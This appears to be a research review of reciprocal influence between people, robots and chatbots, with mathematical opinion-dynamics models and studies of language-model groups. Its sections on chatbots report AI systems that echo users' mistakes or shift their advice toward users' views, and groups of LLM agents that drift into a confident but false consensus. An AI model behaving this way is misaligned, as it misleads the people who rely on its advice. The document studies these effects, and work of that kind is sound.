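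Children's motives for repaying a favour may also differ from those of the adults in the three-person experiment. Tietz, Warneken and Grueneisen (2025), in *Children Cheat to Return a Favor*, gave 184 children aged five to eight a chance to win stickers for an adult partner by peeking during a guessing game. The children peeked more often if the partner had shared a sticker with them earlier. Cheating was highest in the last round, even though the experimenter had announced that it was the last.

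When people are told that an interaction is about to end, they no longer have a reason to impress their partner, but they do have a last chance to reciprocate. Tietz and colleagues think that the children felt they owed their partner and wanted to reciprocate before the end. Adults in the three-person experiment couldn't reciprocate toward the yellow partner by listening to the blue one, so the announced ending could only weaken their motive to listen.

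### Reciprocity between people who are not equals

The Genoa children returned influence to an adult, who was not their equal. Research on favours suggests that this should be unusual. *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships* (Chen and Saxe, 2026) reports six experiments with 599 American adults. In the first four, people read about everyday favours, such as one person buying another a coffee. They then predicted whether the second person would return the favour next time or the first would repeat it, which the researchers call following a precedent.

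Readers in the first experiment rated a returned favour at 4.75 on a seven-point scale and a repeated one at 4.49 when the story described two people with equal power, status or influence. When the relationship was unequal, they rated a returned favour at 3.48 and a repeated one at 5.25. It made no difference whether the higher- or the lower-ranking person had been generous. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences gives the example of a professor who always buys coffee for her students. Saxe suggests there that keeping track of turns is extra work, and that people often find it easier to follow the precedent.

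The last two experiments replaced predictions with choices that affected participants' pay. Participants played two rounds with simulated partners and chose whether to give or receive. In the final experiment, receiving earned two points and giving earned one, but if both players chose the same role, neither got anything. After a successful first round with a higher- or lower-ranking partner, participants kept the same roles roughly 80% of the time, even when this meant giving twice. With an equal-ranking partner, they kept them only about half the time.

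These experiments concern favours such as coffee and carrying heavy boxes, and did not involve giving or taking opinions. They matter because the most plausible explanation of returned influence is that people treat being listened to as a favour. If so, they should feel less need to return it when the other person isn't an equal. The two- and three-person experiments with adults all used people presented as fellow participants. Chen and Saxe suggest that laboratory studies find so much reciprocity because strangers in them count as equals.

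Suppose a doctor changes her mind after hearing what a patient thinks is wrong with him. If they were equals, he might feel he should take her next opinion more seriously in return. But he may instead treat her change of mind as a precedent, expect her to listen again next time, and feel let down if she doesn't. An adviser who ranks above or below the person advised might therefore gain little influence by giving way. This could also apply to a chatbot, since a user may see it as an expert or a servant.

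The Genoa result shows that inequality doesn't always prevent people from returning influence. But the woman was playing a turn-taking game with the child, which may have made them more like equals than a teacher and pupil normally are. A better test would be to tell adults that their partner ranks above or below them, and then vary how much that partner listens.

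## When the partner that listens is a machine

The Freiburg students returned influence to a person but not to a computer. But the computer was little more than a label on a screen, and people may need signs that a partner is social before they feel they owe it anything. A humanoid robot gives more of these signs because it has a face and can greet people.

In *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, Joshua Zonca, Anna Folsø and Alessandra Sciutti tested whether such signs are enough. They gave their length-guessing task to 50 adults. Half believed their partner was a robot called iCub, and the other half believed it was an ordinary computer.

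### Meeting iCub

iCub is a research robot with a movable head, arms and hands, and lights behind its face that form a mouth and eyebrows. Each person in the robot group met it before starting. iCub turned towards them, said hello and waved. It followed their face with its gaze, introduced itself and announced that they would play a game together. Then it said goodbye, turned to a tablet like the one the participant would use, leaned forward and pointed at the screen. An experimenter at the side of the room controlled the timing of this script. The participant then went to another room and did not see the robot during the tasks.

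The computer group skipped the meeting. The same program produced the partner's answers in both groups, so the groups differed only in whether they had the meeting and in what people believed about their partner.

All participants did three tasks in the same order. In the first, they judged 66 lengths alone. In the second, they judged 66 more, saw the partner's estimate after each one, marked ICUB or PC, and could place a final answer anywhere between the two estimates. The partner did not revise in this task, so its influence serves as a baseline. In the third, participants and partner took turns revising. On average, the partner moved 64% of the way towards the participant's estimate in one block of 66 trials and 18% in another, with a gradual change in between.

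Nobody found out the correct lengths. By a rough calculation, the partner's estimates missed by about 10% of the length, and the participants' by 19% or 20%. Under the reliability rule, participants should have given the partner's estimates a weight of about 0.8, and the partner should have given theirs about 0.2. The partner that moved 18% of the way toward the participants' estimates was therefore revising almost exactly as it should, while the one that moved 64% made its answers less accurate by giving the participants' estimates too much weight.

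### Yielding brought the robot no extra influence

At baseline, the robot's influence was 0.35 and the computer's was 0.26 (p = 0.047). Meeting the robot may have made people friendlier towards it or made it look capable. Participants rated the robot's accuracy at 6.24 out of 10 and the computer's at 5.52, though a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. In both groups, the more accurate people thought their partner was relative to themselves, the more weight they gave it.

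In the third task, neither group gave the partner more weight when it yielded. Both groups gave it about 0.02 less, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.093 for the robot and p = 0.121 for the computer).

A result can fail to reach significance because a study was too small, but these figures are precise enough to limit how much reciprocity there could have been with the robot. By a rough calculation, they fit values between −0.04 and just above zero. The Freiburg students' reciprocity with an unseen partner they believed was human averaged 0.05 to 0.08. The task with the robot was different from theirs, but it was close to the one in which people passed on influence in groups of three. So the lack of reciprocity probably comes from the partner being a robot.

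### Yielding as a sign of incompetence

The more the partner yielded in the third task, the higher participants rated their own accuracy compared with the partner's (p < 0.001). The Freiburg students, by contrast, had rated their human partner about equally whether or not he listened. This may be because people see only doubt when a machine yields, whereas a person might also yield out of courtesy.

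Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti also looked for a loss of confidence in people's first estimates, made before they saw the partner's answer. Participants tended to underestimate the lengths, while the partner's estimates scattered evenly around the correct length. A participant who trusted the partner could therefore learn to give longer estimates.

The computer group's errors fell by about 2% of the length in both blocks of the third task. The robot group did not improve, and in the block where the robot yielded, the group's errors rose by about 2% of the length compared with the second task (p = 0.004), or roughly a quarter of a centimetre on a typical trial. The people whose estimates worsened most had also come to rate themselves further above the robot. The researchers conclude that people stop learning from a yielding robot because it looks incompetent.

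The ratings support this better than the errors do. The robot group's errors also rose by about 1% of the length when the robot mostly kept to its own answers. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference between the two blocks could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). The experiment shows that people learned less from the robot than from the computer, but it doesn't clearly show that the robot's yielding was the reason. The computer yielded just as much, but people still learned from it. The researchers suggest that watching the computer weigh two estimates taught people that combining them was a good idea, but it isn't obvious why watching the robot do the same wouldn't have taught them that too.

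Taking the robot's yielding as a sign of doubt misled people in this experiment, though that inference is often sensible. The robot's first estimates were just as accurate when it yielded, and only what it did with them afterwards got worse.

### Were people being polite to the robot?

The yielding robot's influence stayed at about 0.35, though it should have fallen if people lost confidence in the robot. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti note that participants believed the robot could see their final answers, and suggest that people did not want to show their doubts to a partner that had taken their own estimates so seriously. On this reading, people held back from punishing the robot but didn't reward it for listening. *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* lists among its highlights that susceptible robots "can promote reciprocity".

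If politeness protected the robot's influence when it yielded, yielding should have reduced the computer's influence more, because nobody had a reason to be polite to the computer. But yielding reduced influence by about 0.02 in both groups, with no sign of a difference between them (p = 0.927).

The contrast between private doubts and public politeness is also not so clear, because the researchers had told participants that the robot could see both their first estimates and their final answers. The explanation works only if participants thought the robot would see distrust in a final answer but not in a first estimate. That is possible, since a first estimate doesn't openly reject advice, but the experiment didn't test it.

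To test whether people had been keeping up appearances for the sake of later turns, the researchers added the same final block as in the three-person experiment, in which participants made their last revisions after the partner's turns were over. The robot's influence fell by 0.034 (p = 0.014) and the computer's by 0.016 (p = 0.255). The two falls did not differ reliably from each other (p = 0.354), and the researchers accept that they can't draw a conclusion from the difference.

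A shorter account from the same year is less careful. In *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?*, Zonca and Sciutti (2021) write that people hid their distrust from the robot when they expected to deal with it again, but the final block, where evidence of this would have to appear, doesn't show it.

The robot was also out of sight during the tasks. Participants saw a blue line with a name on it, and their only reason to feel watched was the memory of a short scripted meeting, so politeness is a less likely explanation for what they did. But this also makes the experiment little guide to how people would respond to a robot sitting across the table. They might show it more courtesy, or even let it influence them in return. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti say that a robot's physical presence could strengthen or weaken the effects.

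A simpler account fits the results about as well. People trusted the robot somewhat more than the computer from the start, kept the weight they gave each machine roughly constant, and thought slightly less of either machine when it yielded to them.

### Conversations in which both sides can move

A chatbot can do more than move a line on a tablet. It can give reasons, answer objections and explain why it changed its answer. A person can also persuade the chatbot, so an experiment has to measure how much each of them changes their answers.

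Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, studied reciprocal influence with 266 American adults and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Each person rated their agreement with a statement on one of 50 disputed topics, such as whether high schools should make community service compulsory. The researchers had instructed the model to argue the opposite side. One group debated it for at least ten minutes. A second group debated a version that also had each person's demographic details, a one-sentence self-description and their opinions on related matters. A control group read a fixed statement of the opposing view. Afterwards, people rated their agreement again, and the researchers had the model produce a rating from the conversation transcript.

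On a five-point scale, the standard chatbot and its user began 3.46 points apart and ended 1.71 points apart. The chatbot's rating moved by 1.19 points on average. The ratings of people who debated it moved by 0.87, but those of people who only read a statement moved by 0.75, so the debate added about 0.12, which could easily be chance (p = 0.48).

Dividing these numbers by the starting gap makes them comparable to those from the dot and length experiments. The user's influence on the model was about 0.34, and the model's influence on the user, beyond what a written statement achieved, was about 0.04. Both figures are rough because Jiang and colleagues recorded only the size of each change, so someone who hardened their view counts the same as someone who softened it.

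Some people did move, although the averages don't show it. In 44 of the 84 conversations with the standard chatbot, the gap closed mainly because the model moved, and in 22 it closed mainly because the person did.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that personal information clearly increased movement on both sides. With the personalised chatbot, the model moved by 1.48 points and people by 0.93. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the increase for the model could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10), and the increase for people is almost certainly uninformative (p ≈ 0.76).

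The two sides are also hard to compare because they were measured differently. The researchers measured people's opinions before and after, but they set the model's starting position through its instructions and asked it for a rating only at the end. A model that argues hard for one side because of its instructions may still give a moderate rating when asked, which would look like a change in position. The control group can't correct for this because a fixed statement can't change.

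In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) adapted the two-sided method to 480 debates about climate change between pairs of language models. They tracked each model's position by asking it for a rating after every round and by counting how often it accepted or rejected the other model's arguments. The two measures agreed exactly only about a third of the time, and differed by around 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Part of the mismatch comes from the counting rule, which treats every acceptance as a move of one full point. Still, a model can accept many of the other's arguments and then report much the same opinion as before.

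Models do not always move towards their conversation partner. When two copies of GPT-6 Luna debated, the gap between them shrank by 1.26 points on average. When GPT-6 Luna debated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the gap grew by 0.83 or 0.70 points, depending on which model had which role.

Jiang and colleagues could not say how far GPT-4o should have shifted in response to users' arguments, because they used topics without agreed answers. The model shifted after 40% of messages with a personal story and 41% of messages with a logical argument, although they single out personal stories as especially likely to shift it. A model that simply responded to emotional appeals would probably have shifted noticeably more often after personal stories, but one that weighed arguments well might be expected to favour the logical ones.

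In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, a task with expert answers. The participants then discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and ranked the items again. GPT-4o recommended more wrong items to people who had more wrong items on their own lists, about one extra for every four on the person's list. People's final rankings were worse when GPT-4o's advice repeated more of their own mistakes.

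People in that position may think they have a second opinion when it is partly their own. The evidence is only a correlation, however. People and language models may tend to choose some of the same wrong items, and every participant discussed a ranking with GPT-4o, so there was no independent advice to compare. Training helped a little. People who learned to leave their assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism got advice that less often placed a wrong item at the same rank as they had, but their mistakes still appeared in the advice about as often as without training.

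### Does a chatbot that gives way gain influence later?

An adviser that gives way loses influence in the short run, because it stops arguing for its original answer. For example, in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it with anyone.

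When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In live conversations, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues think the model came to resemble its users by accommodating their views. They didn't vary what users said, so something else about the conversations could have contributed, but the £60 drop is very large.

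Users don't seem to have reciprocated. They donated £25.80 on average after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and the differences could be due to chance. Yet they rated the model as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, so people can evidently rate an adviser highly without changing what they do. The model also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and shared more facts, so its readiness to agree is only one possible reason for the ratings.

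If giving way does earn influence, then, the effect should appear on later questions, which is how the dot-location experiments measured reciprocity. Neither the donation experiment nor GPT-4o's debates tested this, because each person had one conversation on one subject and the researchers didn't control how far the model yielded. The people in those debates also underestimated how much the gap had closed, and people are unlikely to reciprocate a concession they haven't noticed.

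Sun and Wang (2025) come closer in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, because they controlled whether the chatbot adapted to the user's position. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that opened with a balanced overview. It then argued for the user's position with half of them and kept presenting both sides with the rest. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot complimented the user.

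People felt less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws when the chatbot came to agree with them (p = 0.004). The effect on how authentic it seemed depended on its tone. Without compliments, the chatbot that adapted scored 4.09 out of 7 for authenticity, and the one that stayed balanced scored 3.71. With compliments, the adapting chatbot scored lower, at 3.55 compared with 4.03. This reversal was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but by a rough calculation neither gap is significant on its own. Sun and Wang argue that a chatbot that adapts in a neutral tone could lead people to trust it too much.

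That would be the opposite of what happened with iCub, where yielding made the partner look less competent. The two results may not conflict. A question about length has a right answer, and a partner that keeps abandoning its guesses looks bad at guessing. Someone who gives an opinion about self-driving cars may take the chatbot's agreement as a sign that it has understood them. But Sun and Wang measured trust with questionnaires and didn't test how far people then followed the chatbot's answer to a new question.

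A non-exhaustive literature search found no experiment that varied how readily a chatbot gives in when users disagree and then measured how much they relied on it later. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would fix the accuracy of the chatbot's first answers, script how often it gave in, and then measure how much weight people gave its advice on new questions.

They would also have to decide whether to tell people which answers were right, because this could change the result. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an assistant's record of helpful or unhelpful advice affected how much people followed it only when those people got feedback on the answers. The iCub participants got no feedback, so they had to judge their partner by other signs, such as whether it stuck to its guesses. People who can check a chatbot's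 answers may care much less about whether it gave way to them.

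## Mathematical models of mutual influence

In most experiments so far, a script set how much one side changed. In an ordinary conversation, both sides can change, and each change affects the next. Mathematical models help researchers work out where the two sides end up and what one side loses by giving way more than the other.

### Two people who keep averaging

In the averaging model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions. Suppose person 1 starts with the opinion x1 and person 2 with x2. In every round, person 1 moves a fraction w1 of the way towards person 2's current opinion, and person 2 moves a fraction w2 of the way towards person 1's. The experiments measured influence as this fraction, so w1 is person 2's influence on person 1.

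Together the two moves cover w1 + w2 of the gap, which leaves

new gap = (1 − w1 − w2) × old gap

The gap therefore shrinks by the same factor in every round, as long as w1 + w2 is more than 0 and less than 2. If the weights add up to more than 1, the two people swap sides in each round as they converge. If both weights are exactly 1, they swap opinions every round and never converge.

To find where they meet, take the sum w2 × (person 1's opinion) + w1 × (person 2's opinion). Person 1's move changes this sum by w1 × w2 × gap. Person 2 moves in the opposite direction and changes it back by the same amount, so the sum stays constant. At the end both hold the same opinion, and the sum equals w1 + w2 times that opinion. Therefore

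final opinion = (w2·x1 + w1·x2) ÷ (w1 + w2)

Ana guessed that the suitcase weighed 18 kilograms and Ben guessed 22. She moved a quarter of the way towards his guess and he moved halfway towards hers. If they carried on like this, the gap would shrink to a quarter of its size each round, and they would meet at 19.3 kilograms, closer to Ana's guess because Ben moves further each time.

The ratio of the weights determines where they meet, and the sum determines how fast. If Ana and Ben each gave the other's estimate half as much weight, they would need more rounds but would still meet at 19.3. So in this model, people's tendency to underweight advice does no lasting harm if everyone does it to the same degree and the conversation goes on long enough.

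Accuracy suffers when the better judge yields more. Ben is the better judge, so his first guess should get four fifths of the weight, but it gets only a third in the combined guess of 19.3 kilograms. A guess weighted this way has a standard deviation of about 1.4 kilograms, which is lower than Ana's 2 but higher than the 1 Ben had before he listened to her.

### People who stay tied to their first opinion

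The averaging model predicts that two people who keep listening to each other will eventually agree, which is too optimistic. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed it in 1990 by letting people stay partly tied to the opinion they started with:

next opinion = (1 − θ) × weighted average + θ × first opinion

Here θ is a person's stubbornness. At 0 this is the averaging model, and at 1 the person never moves. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the general solution for a group:

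final opinions = (I − (I − Θ)W)⁻¹ Θ × first opinions

W is the table of weights that people give each other, Θ is a table with their stubbornness values on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. For two people, one only needs to find the pair of opinions at which neither person's opinion changes any more. If Ana and Ben both have a stubbornness of 0.2, they settle at 19 and 20 kilograms.

If only Ana is stubborn, both end up at her first guess, 18. Ben keeps moving towards her while any gap remains, and she keeps moving back towards her first guess, so they can't settle anywhere else. This happens however little weight Ben gives her, as long as he gives her some. An adviser who isn't attached to his first answer will eventually adopt in full the view of a person who is attached to theirs.

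Friedkin and Johnsen tested their model on 30 groups of four people, in an experiment that Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks*. The groups discussed hypothetical choices, such as whether to put an inheritance into safe or risky investments. Each member stated how confident they would need to be before taking the risk, talked with the others for fifteen minutes and answered again. Each then divided chips among themselves and the others to show who had influenced them. With the chips as weights, the model's predictions were close to the final answers. But people divided the chips after they knew how far their answers had moved, so the weights may partly reflect the outcome they were used to predict.

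### Influence that runs both ways

Researchers use "reciprocity" in two senses. In the dot-location experiments, it meant that one person's weight responded to the other's. Mathematicians also use it for influence that runs both ways, whether or not either weight responds to the other.

Two-way influence is enough to make opinions settle, even in large groups whose weights keep changing. Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2011) proved this in *Convergence of type-symmetric and cut-balanced consensus seeking systems (extended version)*. In their model, the opinion x_i of person i changes continuously at the rate

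dx_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij(t) × (x_j − x_i)

where a_ij(t), which is never negative, is the strength of person j's pull on person i at time t. Their condition, called cut-balance, requires a fixed number K, at least 1, such that for every way of splitting the group into a part S and the rest, and at every moment,

Σ a_ij(t) ≤ K × Σ a_ji(t), summed over all i in S and all j outside S

If neither part of the group ever influences the other more than K times as strongly as the other influences it, every person's opinion approaches a fixed value within the range of the starting opinions.

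But the group may not reach agreement. Two people end up with the same opinion if the total pull between them over time is infinite, or if a chain of such links connects them. Otherwise their final opinions normally differ. For example, if people respond only to others whose opinions lie within one unit of their own, the group settles into clusters. People in the same cluster agree, and any two clusters are at least one unit apart.

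The proof is easiest to follow when the condition holds for every pair of people. It ranks the opinions from lowest to highest and adds up the lowest few, counting each one 1/K as much as the one below it. People outside this group hold higher opinions, so they can only pull the total up. When two people inside it pull on each other, the lower opinion rises and the higher one falls. The higher one can fall up to K times as fast as the lower one rises, but it counts at most 1/K as much, so the total can't go down. The total also stays bounded, because no opinion leaves the starting range, so it must settle. Applying this argument to the lowest opinion, then to the lowest two, and so on, shows that every opinion settles.

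Without the limit K, opinions may never settle. Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis give an example in which two people settle near 3 and −3 while a third swings between 1 and −1 forever. The third person also pulls on the other two, but his pull on them keeps getting weaker relative to their pull on him.

People who take turns, as in the dot-location task, don't influence each other at the same moment. Martin and Hendrickx (2014) showed in *Continuous-Time Consensus under Non-Instantaneous Reciprocity* that opinions still settle if influence balances over successive periods and the total influence within each period stays below a fixed limit. Without that limit, one person can pull another almost all the way to their own opinion and only then start to listen, when they hardly disagree anymore. Their influence weights can then balance even though only one person's opinion has changed much.

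The cut-balance theorem also allows the weights to depend on the opinions. It guarantees that opinions settle, but not that they become more accurate. If Ana and Ben both guess too low, they will agree on a number that is too low.

### When yielding earns an adviser more weight

Cut-balance doesn't require anyone to return influence. To see what happens when a person does, suppose that the weight w they give an adviser follows the rule

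w = 0.30 + 0.15 × s

where s is the adviser's susceptibility, the fraction of the gap the adviser moves in each round. This is an illustration and not an established law. Its numbers roughly fit the 2018 dot-location data, since a partner who moved 7% of the way would get a weight of about 0.31 and one who moved 50% would get about 0.375.

The person starts at 0 and the adviser at 10, and both keep revising their answers to the same question. By the formula for the averaging model, they end at

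10 × w ÷ (w + s)

With s = 0.07 they end near 8.2, and with s = 0.5 they end near 4.3. The person gives more weight in each round to the adviser who yields, but that adviser has much less influence on where they end.

Under this rule, yielding always costs the adviser influence on the question at hand. The final opinion depends on the ratio of the two weights, which is

w ÷ s = 0.30 ÷ s + 0.15

and this falls whenever s rises. Replacing 0.15 with a larger number wouldn't help, because the person already gives the adviser a weight of 0.30 for nothing. To gain by yielding, the adviser would need the person's weight to grow by a larger percentage than the adviser's own. Here the adviser's weight grows sevenfold and the person's by about a fifth. Even a person who fully adopted the adviser's current answer in every round would end at only 6.7 if the adviser kept moving halfway.

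So yielding can benefit the adviser only on other questions. Suppose they again start 10 points apart on the next question, and this time the person revises once. Having yielded earlier gains the adviser about 0.65 points on this question, but it lost 3.9 points on the first. It would take six such questions to make up the loss, and the goodwill might not last that long, since the participants in 2022 responded mainly to their partner's latest turn. An adviser that wanted influence would do best to yield only on questions that don't matter to it.

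The dot-location experiments could reveal only the gain in influence from yielding. Each trial used a new dot, and only one of the pair revised their answer. The student therefore never had to revise an answer about a dot on which the partner had just yielded, so yielding couldn't reduce the partner's influence on that answer.

Whether yielding improves the shared answer depends on who knows more. If the person and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the firm adviser has too much influence, and the typical error is about 17% larger than with the yielding adviser. If the adviser's typical error is half the person's, the firm adviser's influence is almost exactly right, and the typical error is more than a third larger with the yielding adviser.

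### Agents who reward those who value them

People may also give weight to those who think well of them. Deffuant, Carletti and Huet (2018) based *The Leviathan model* on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's remark that people want others to value them as highly as they value themselves. Each agent in the simulation has an opinion, between −1 and 1, of itself and every other agent. The agents meet in random pairs and perceive each other's opinions with some error.

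At each meeting an agent moves towards its partner's opinions of the two of them and of a few acquaintances. How far it moves depends on an overall strength, ρ, multiplied by

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(its opinion of the partner − its opinion of itself) ÷ σ))

This factor is 0.5 when an agent rates its partner and itself equally. It approaches 1 when the agent rates its partner far above itself, and 0 when it rates its partner far below. A smaller σ makes this change steeper.

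A separate vanity rule changes the agent's opinion of its partner by

ω × (the partner's opinion of the agent − the agent's opinion of itself)

Suppose Ana rates both herself and Ben at 0.2, and Ben rates her at 0.6. If ω is 0.3, vanity raises her opinion of him to 0.32. With σ at 0.3, this raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, so his opinions will influence her more next time. Deffuant and colleagues write that the agents "believe those who flatter them". If Ben had rated her at −0.2, p would have dropped to 0.4.

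The group pattern depends mainly on how strong vanity is compared with the spread of opinions:

| Pattern | When it appears | What the group looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Vanity is weak | Agents agree on everyone's standing, with many low reputations and few high ones |
| Dominance | Vanity is somewhat stronger | One agent has a high reputation and most others have very low ones |
| Crisis | The two are closer to balance | Every agent has a very low opinion of all the others and of itself |
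| Elite | Vanity is stronger than the spread of opinions | Some agents have a high self-opinion and one ally each, while the rest have no allies and think badly of themselves |
| Equality | Vanity is much stronger | Each agent has a few mutual friends and a very low opinion of everyone else |

The conditions overlap, and some groups alternate between crisis and dominance. A leader emerges, a rival catches up, the two destroy each other's reputations, and general distrust returns.

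Rewarding admiration produces a lot of hostility. Agents listen most to those who admire them, so they come to think better of themselves than the others do on average. Each agent then sees most of the group as undervaluing it and lowers its opinion of them, and they respond in kind. In one run with 40 agents and strong vanity, each agent finished with three or four friends and disliked the rest.

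Some of the inequality arises without vanity. In *Do interactions among unequal agents undermine those of low status?*, Deffuant and Roubin (2021) dropped the vanity rule but still let agents listen more to those they rated above themselves. When the agents started out very unequal, opinions about high-status agents rose, while opinions about low-status agents stagnated, or fell if the agents also gossiped about others.

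These are simulations, and the dot-location results don't fit the vanity rule very well, because liking a partner didn't predict how much weight students gave him. So the Leviathan model is a better guide to flattery than to yielding. Its equations suggest that an agent who praised everyone and needed no praise in return would gain regard at each meeting. It would also raise the others' opinions of themselves, so anyone less generous with praise would seem to undervalue them.

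### How far language models yield

In 2026, several groups fitted these mathematical models to conversations between language models. These were mostly small or older language models talking to each other, so the results are only a rough guide to how a current chatbot treats a person. But they do measure the two things that matter most in the equations, which are how much weight a language model gives to others and how firmly it holds to a position of its own.

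In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model discussed "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. The researchers chose a fictional person so that the models would have no established view of him. Each copy started with a different assigned attitude, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and a program scored the tone of every message.

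In the Friedkin–Johnsen fits, average stubbornness ranged from 0.02 for Mistral Large to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini, so the models gave little weight to their first opinions. However, the prompt included an instruction to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to an instruction to average. The weights between particular models also look unreliable. In a mixed group, DeepSeek V3 gave Qwen2.5 a weight of 0.76, but in a second run, with its own first opinion added to the prompt, it gave Qwen2.5 no weight.

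Models behave differently on subjects where they already lean one way. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, had networks of 30 copies of a model discuss climate change, gun control or vaccines. They added a pull towards a default opinion, which all copies of a model share on a given topic:

next opinion = λ_self × own opinion + λ_neigh × neighbours' average + λ_0 × first opinion + λ_b × default opinion

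The four weights add up to 1. The weight on the first opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts repeatedly stated each copy's assigned opinion. The weight on the default was between 0.17 and 0.37, and including it reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

These weights also imply how far a copy would yield to neighbours who never changed their minds. The weight on its own current opinion affects only the speed, so the neighbours' share of its final opinion would be λ_neigh ÷ (λ_neigh + λ_0 + λ_b). A rough calculation from the published weights gives these shares:

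| Model | Climate change | Gun control | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 21% | 49% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3 | 33% | 16% | 44% |

Llama 3.1's opinions would hardly shift on any of the topics, while Gemma 3's would shift about halfway on gun control and almost not at all on vaccines. Probine and colleagues warn that the default may partly reflect their prompts or how they scored opinions, rather than the model's own leaning.

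In both studies, the opinion researchers assigned to a model had little effect. The models followed one another on Noah, where they had no default view, and drifted towards their defaults on public controversies. A default can therefore anchor a model much as a first opinion anchors a stubborn person. Without one, the model is more like the adviser who ends up agreeing completely.

In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) found a similar pull toward a model's default opinion in two-way dialogues on twelve topics. In all six models, the default explained more of the opinion change than any other factor. On questions with a scientific consensus, such as vaccination, the defaults lay close to that consensus, so resisting a partner on these questions would usually make a model more accurate.

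Language models also revise their answers in ways that averaging can't produce. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured influence in eight small open models with the ratio psychologists use to measure how much people follow advice, but kept the negative values. He placed a confidence level in the chat history as if the model had already stated it, then presented another agent's figure. Depending on the model, between 5% and 24% of revisions moved away from that figure. Some of this may be drift rather than resistance, since the models also changed their answers without input from another agent.

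Such drift can take a group to an outcome that averaging would not predict. When twelve copies of a small Qwen model discussed a false claim, their confidence in it fell, while the averaging model predicted a rise towards the group's starting average. Groups of two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, finished with 73% and 79% confidence in false claims. The averaging model predicted single revisions reasonably well, but small errors in the same direction added up over the rounds.

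Tying agents to their first opinions limits this kind of error. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers set the agents' stubbornness in advance and could recover it by fitting a Friedkin–Johnsen model to the conversations. Putting an opinion into words distorted it slightly, in a different way for each model. In groups that yielded freely, these distortions accumulated into a confident but wrong consensus, while groups tied to their first opinions ended much closer to where they should have.

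## Recommenders that learn from clicks

A recommender only chooses what a person sees next, based on their past clicks. Unlike the advisers in the models so far, which changed people's minds by sharing an opinion, it has no opinion about the subject. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) works out what happens when a recommender of this kind runs a single reader's news feed. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and several later models build on it.

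### One reader and one feed

Suppose a town is thinking of closing its centre to cars, and Ana follows the debate in a news app. Her opinion is a number between −1, completely against the plan, and 1, completely in favour. Every item the app shows her is either in favour (+1) or against (−1). After each item, her opinion becomes

next opinion = α × first opinion + β × current opinion + γ × item

The three weights add up to 1. This model is a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model with news items in place of other people. The weight γ sets how strongly each item influences Ana's opinion, and α sets how strongly her initial opinion continues to influence it.

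Ana may also click on the item. The chance that she does is

½ + ½ × current opinion × item

At an opinion of 0.2, she clicks on 60% of the items in favour and 40% of those against.

The app can observe only her clicks, not her opinion. It starts by showing her one item from each side in random order. After that, it compares the proportion of items shown from each side that she has clicked on. It shows the side with the higher proportion with probability 1 − ε and the other side with probability ε, and picks at random if there is a tie. It uses proportions rather than totals because the side it shows more often would collect more clicks anyway. Occasionally showing the less successful side is called exploration.

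Now let Ana's first opinion be 0.2, with weights of 0.1 on that opinion, 0.8 on her current opinion and 0.1 on the news. If items in favour come to dominate, the average item has the value 1 − 2ε, and her expected opinion settles at

(α × first opinion + γ × (1 − 2ε)) ÷ (α + γ) = 0.1 + 0.5 × (1 − 2ε)

The share of items she clicks on settles at

½ + ½ × (1 − 2ε) × opinion

If items against the plan dominate instead, the signs in front of the (1 − 2ε) terms change. The table gives both outcomes.

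| Share of items from the less-clicked side | Opinion if items in favour dominate | Click rate | Opinion if items against dominate | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced news) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 0.59 | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0% (no exploration) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.70 |

Balanced news moves Ana slightly towards the middle, from 0.2 to 0.1, with a click rate of 0.5. With 10% exploration, she ends at 0.5 and the click rate is 0.7. With no exploration, she ends at 0.6 and the click rate is 0.8.

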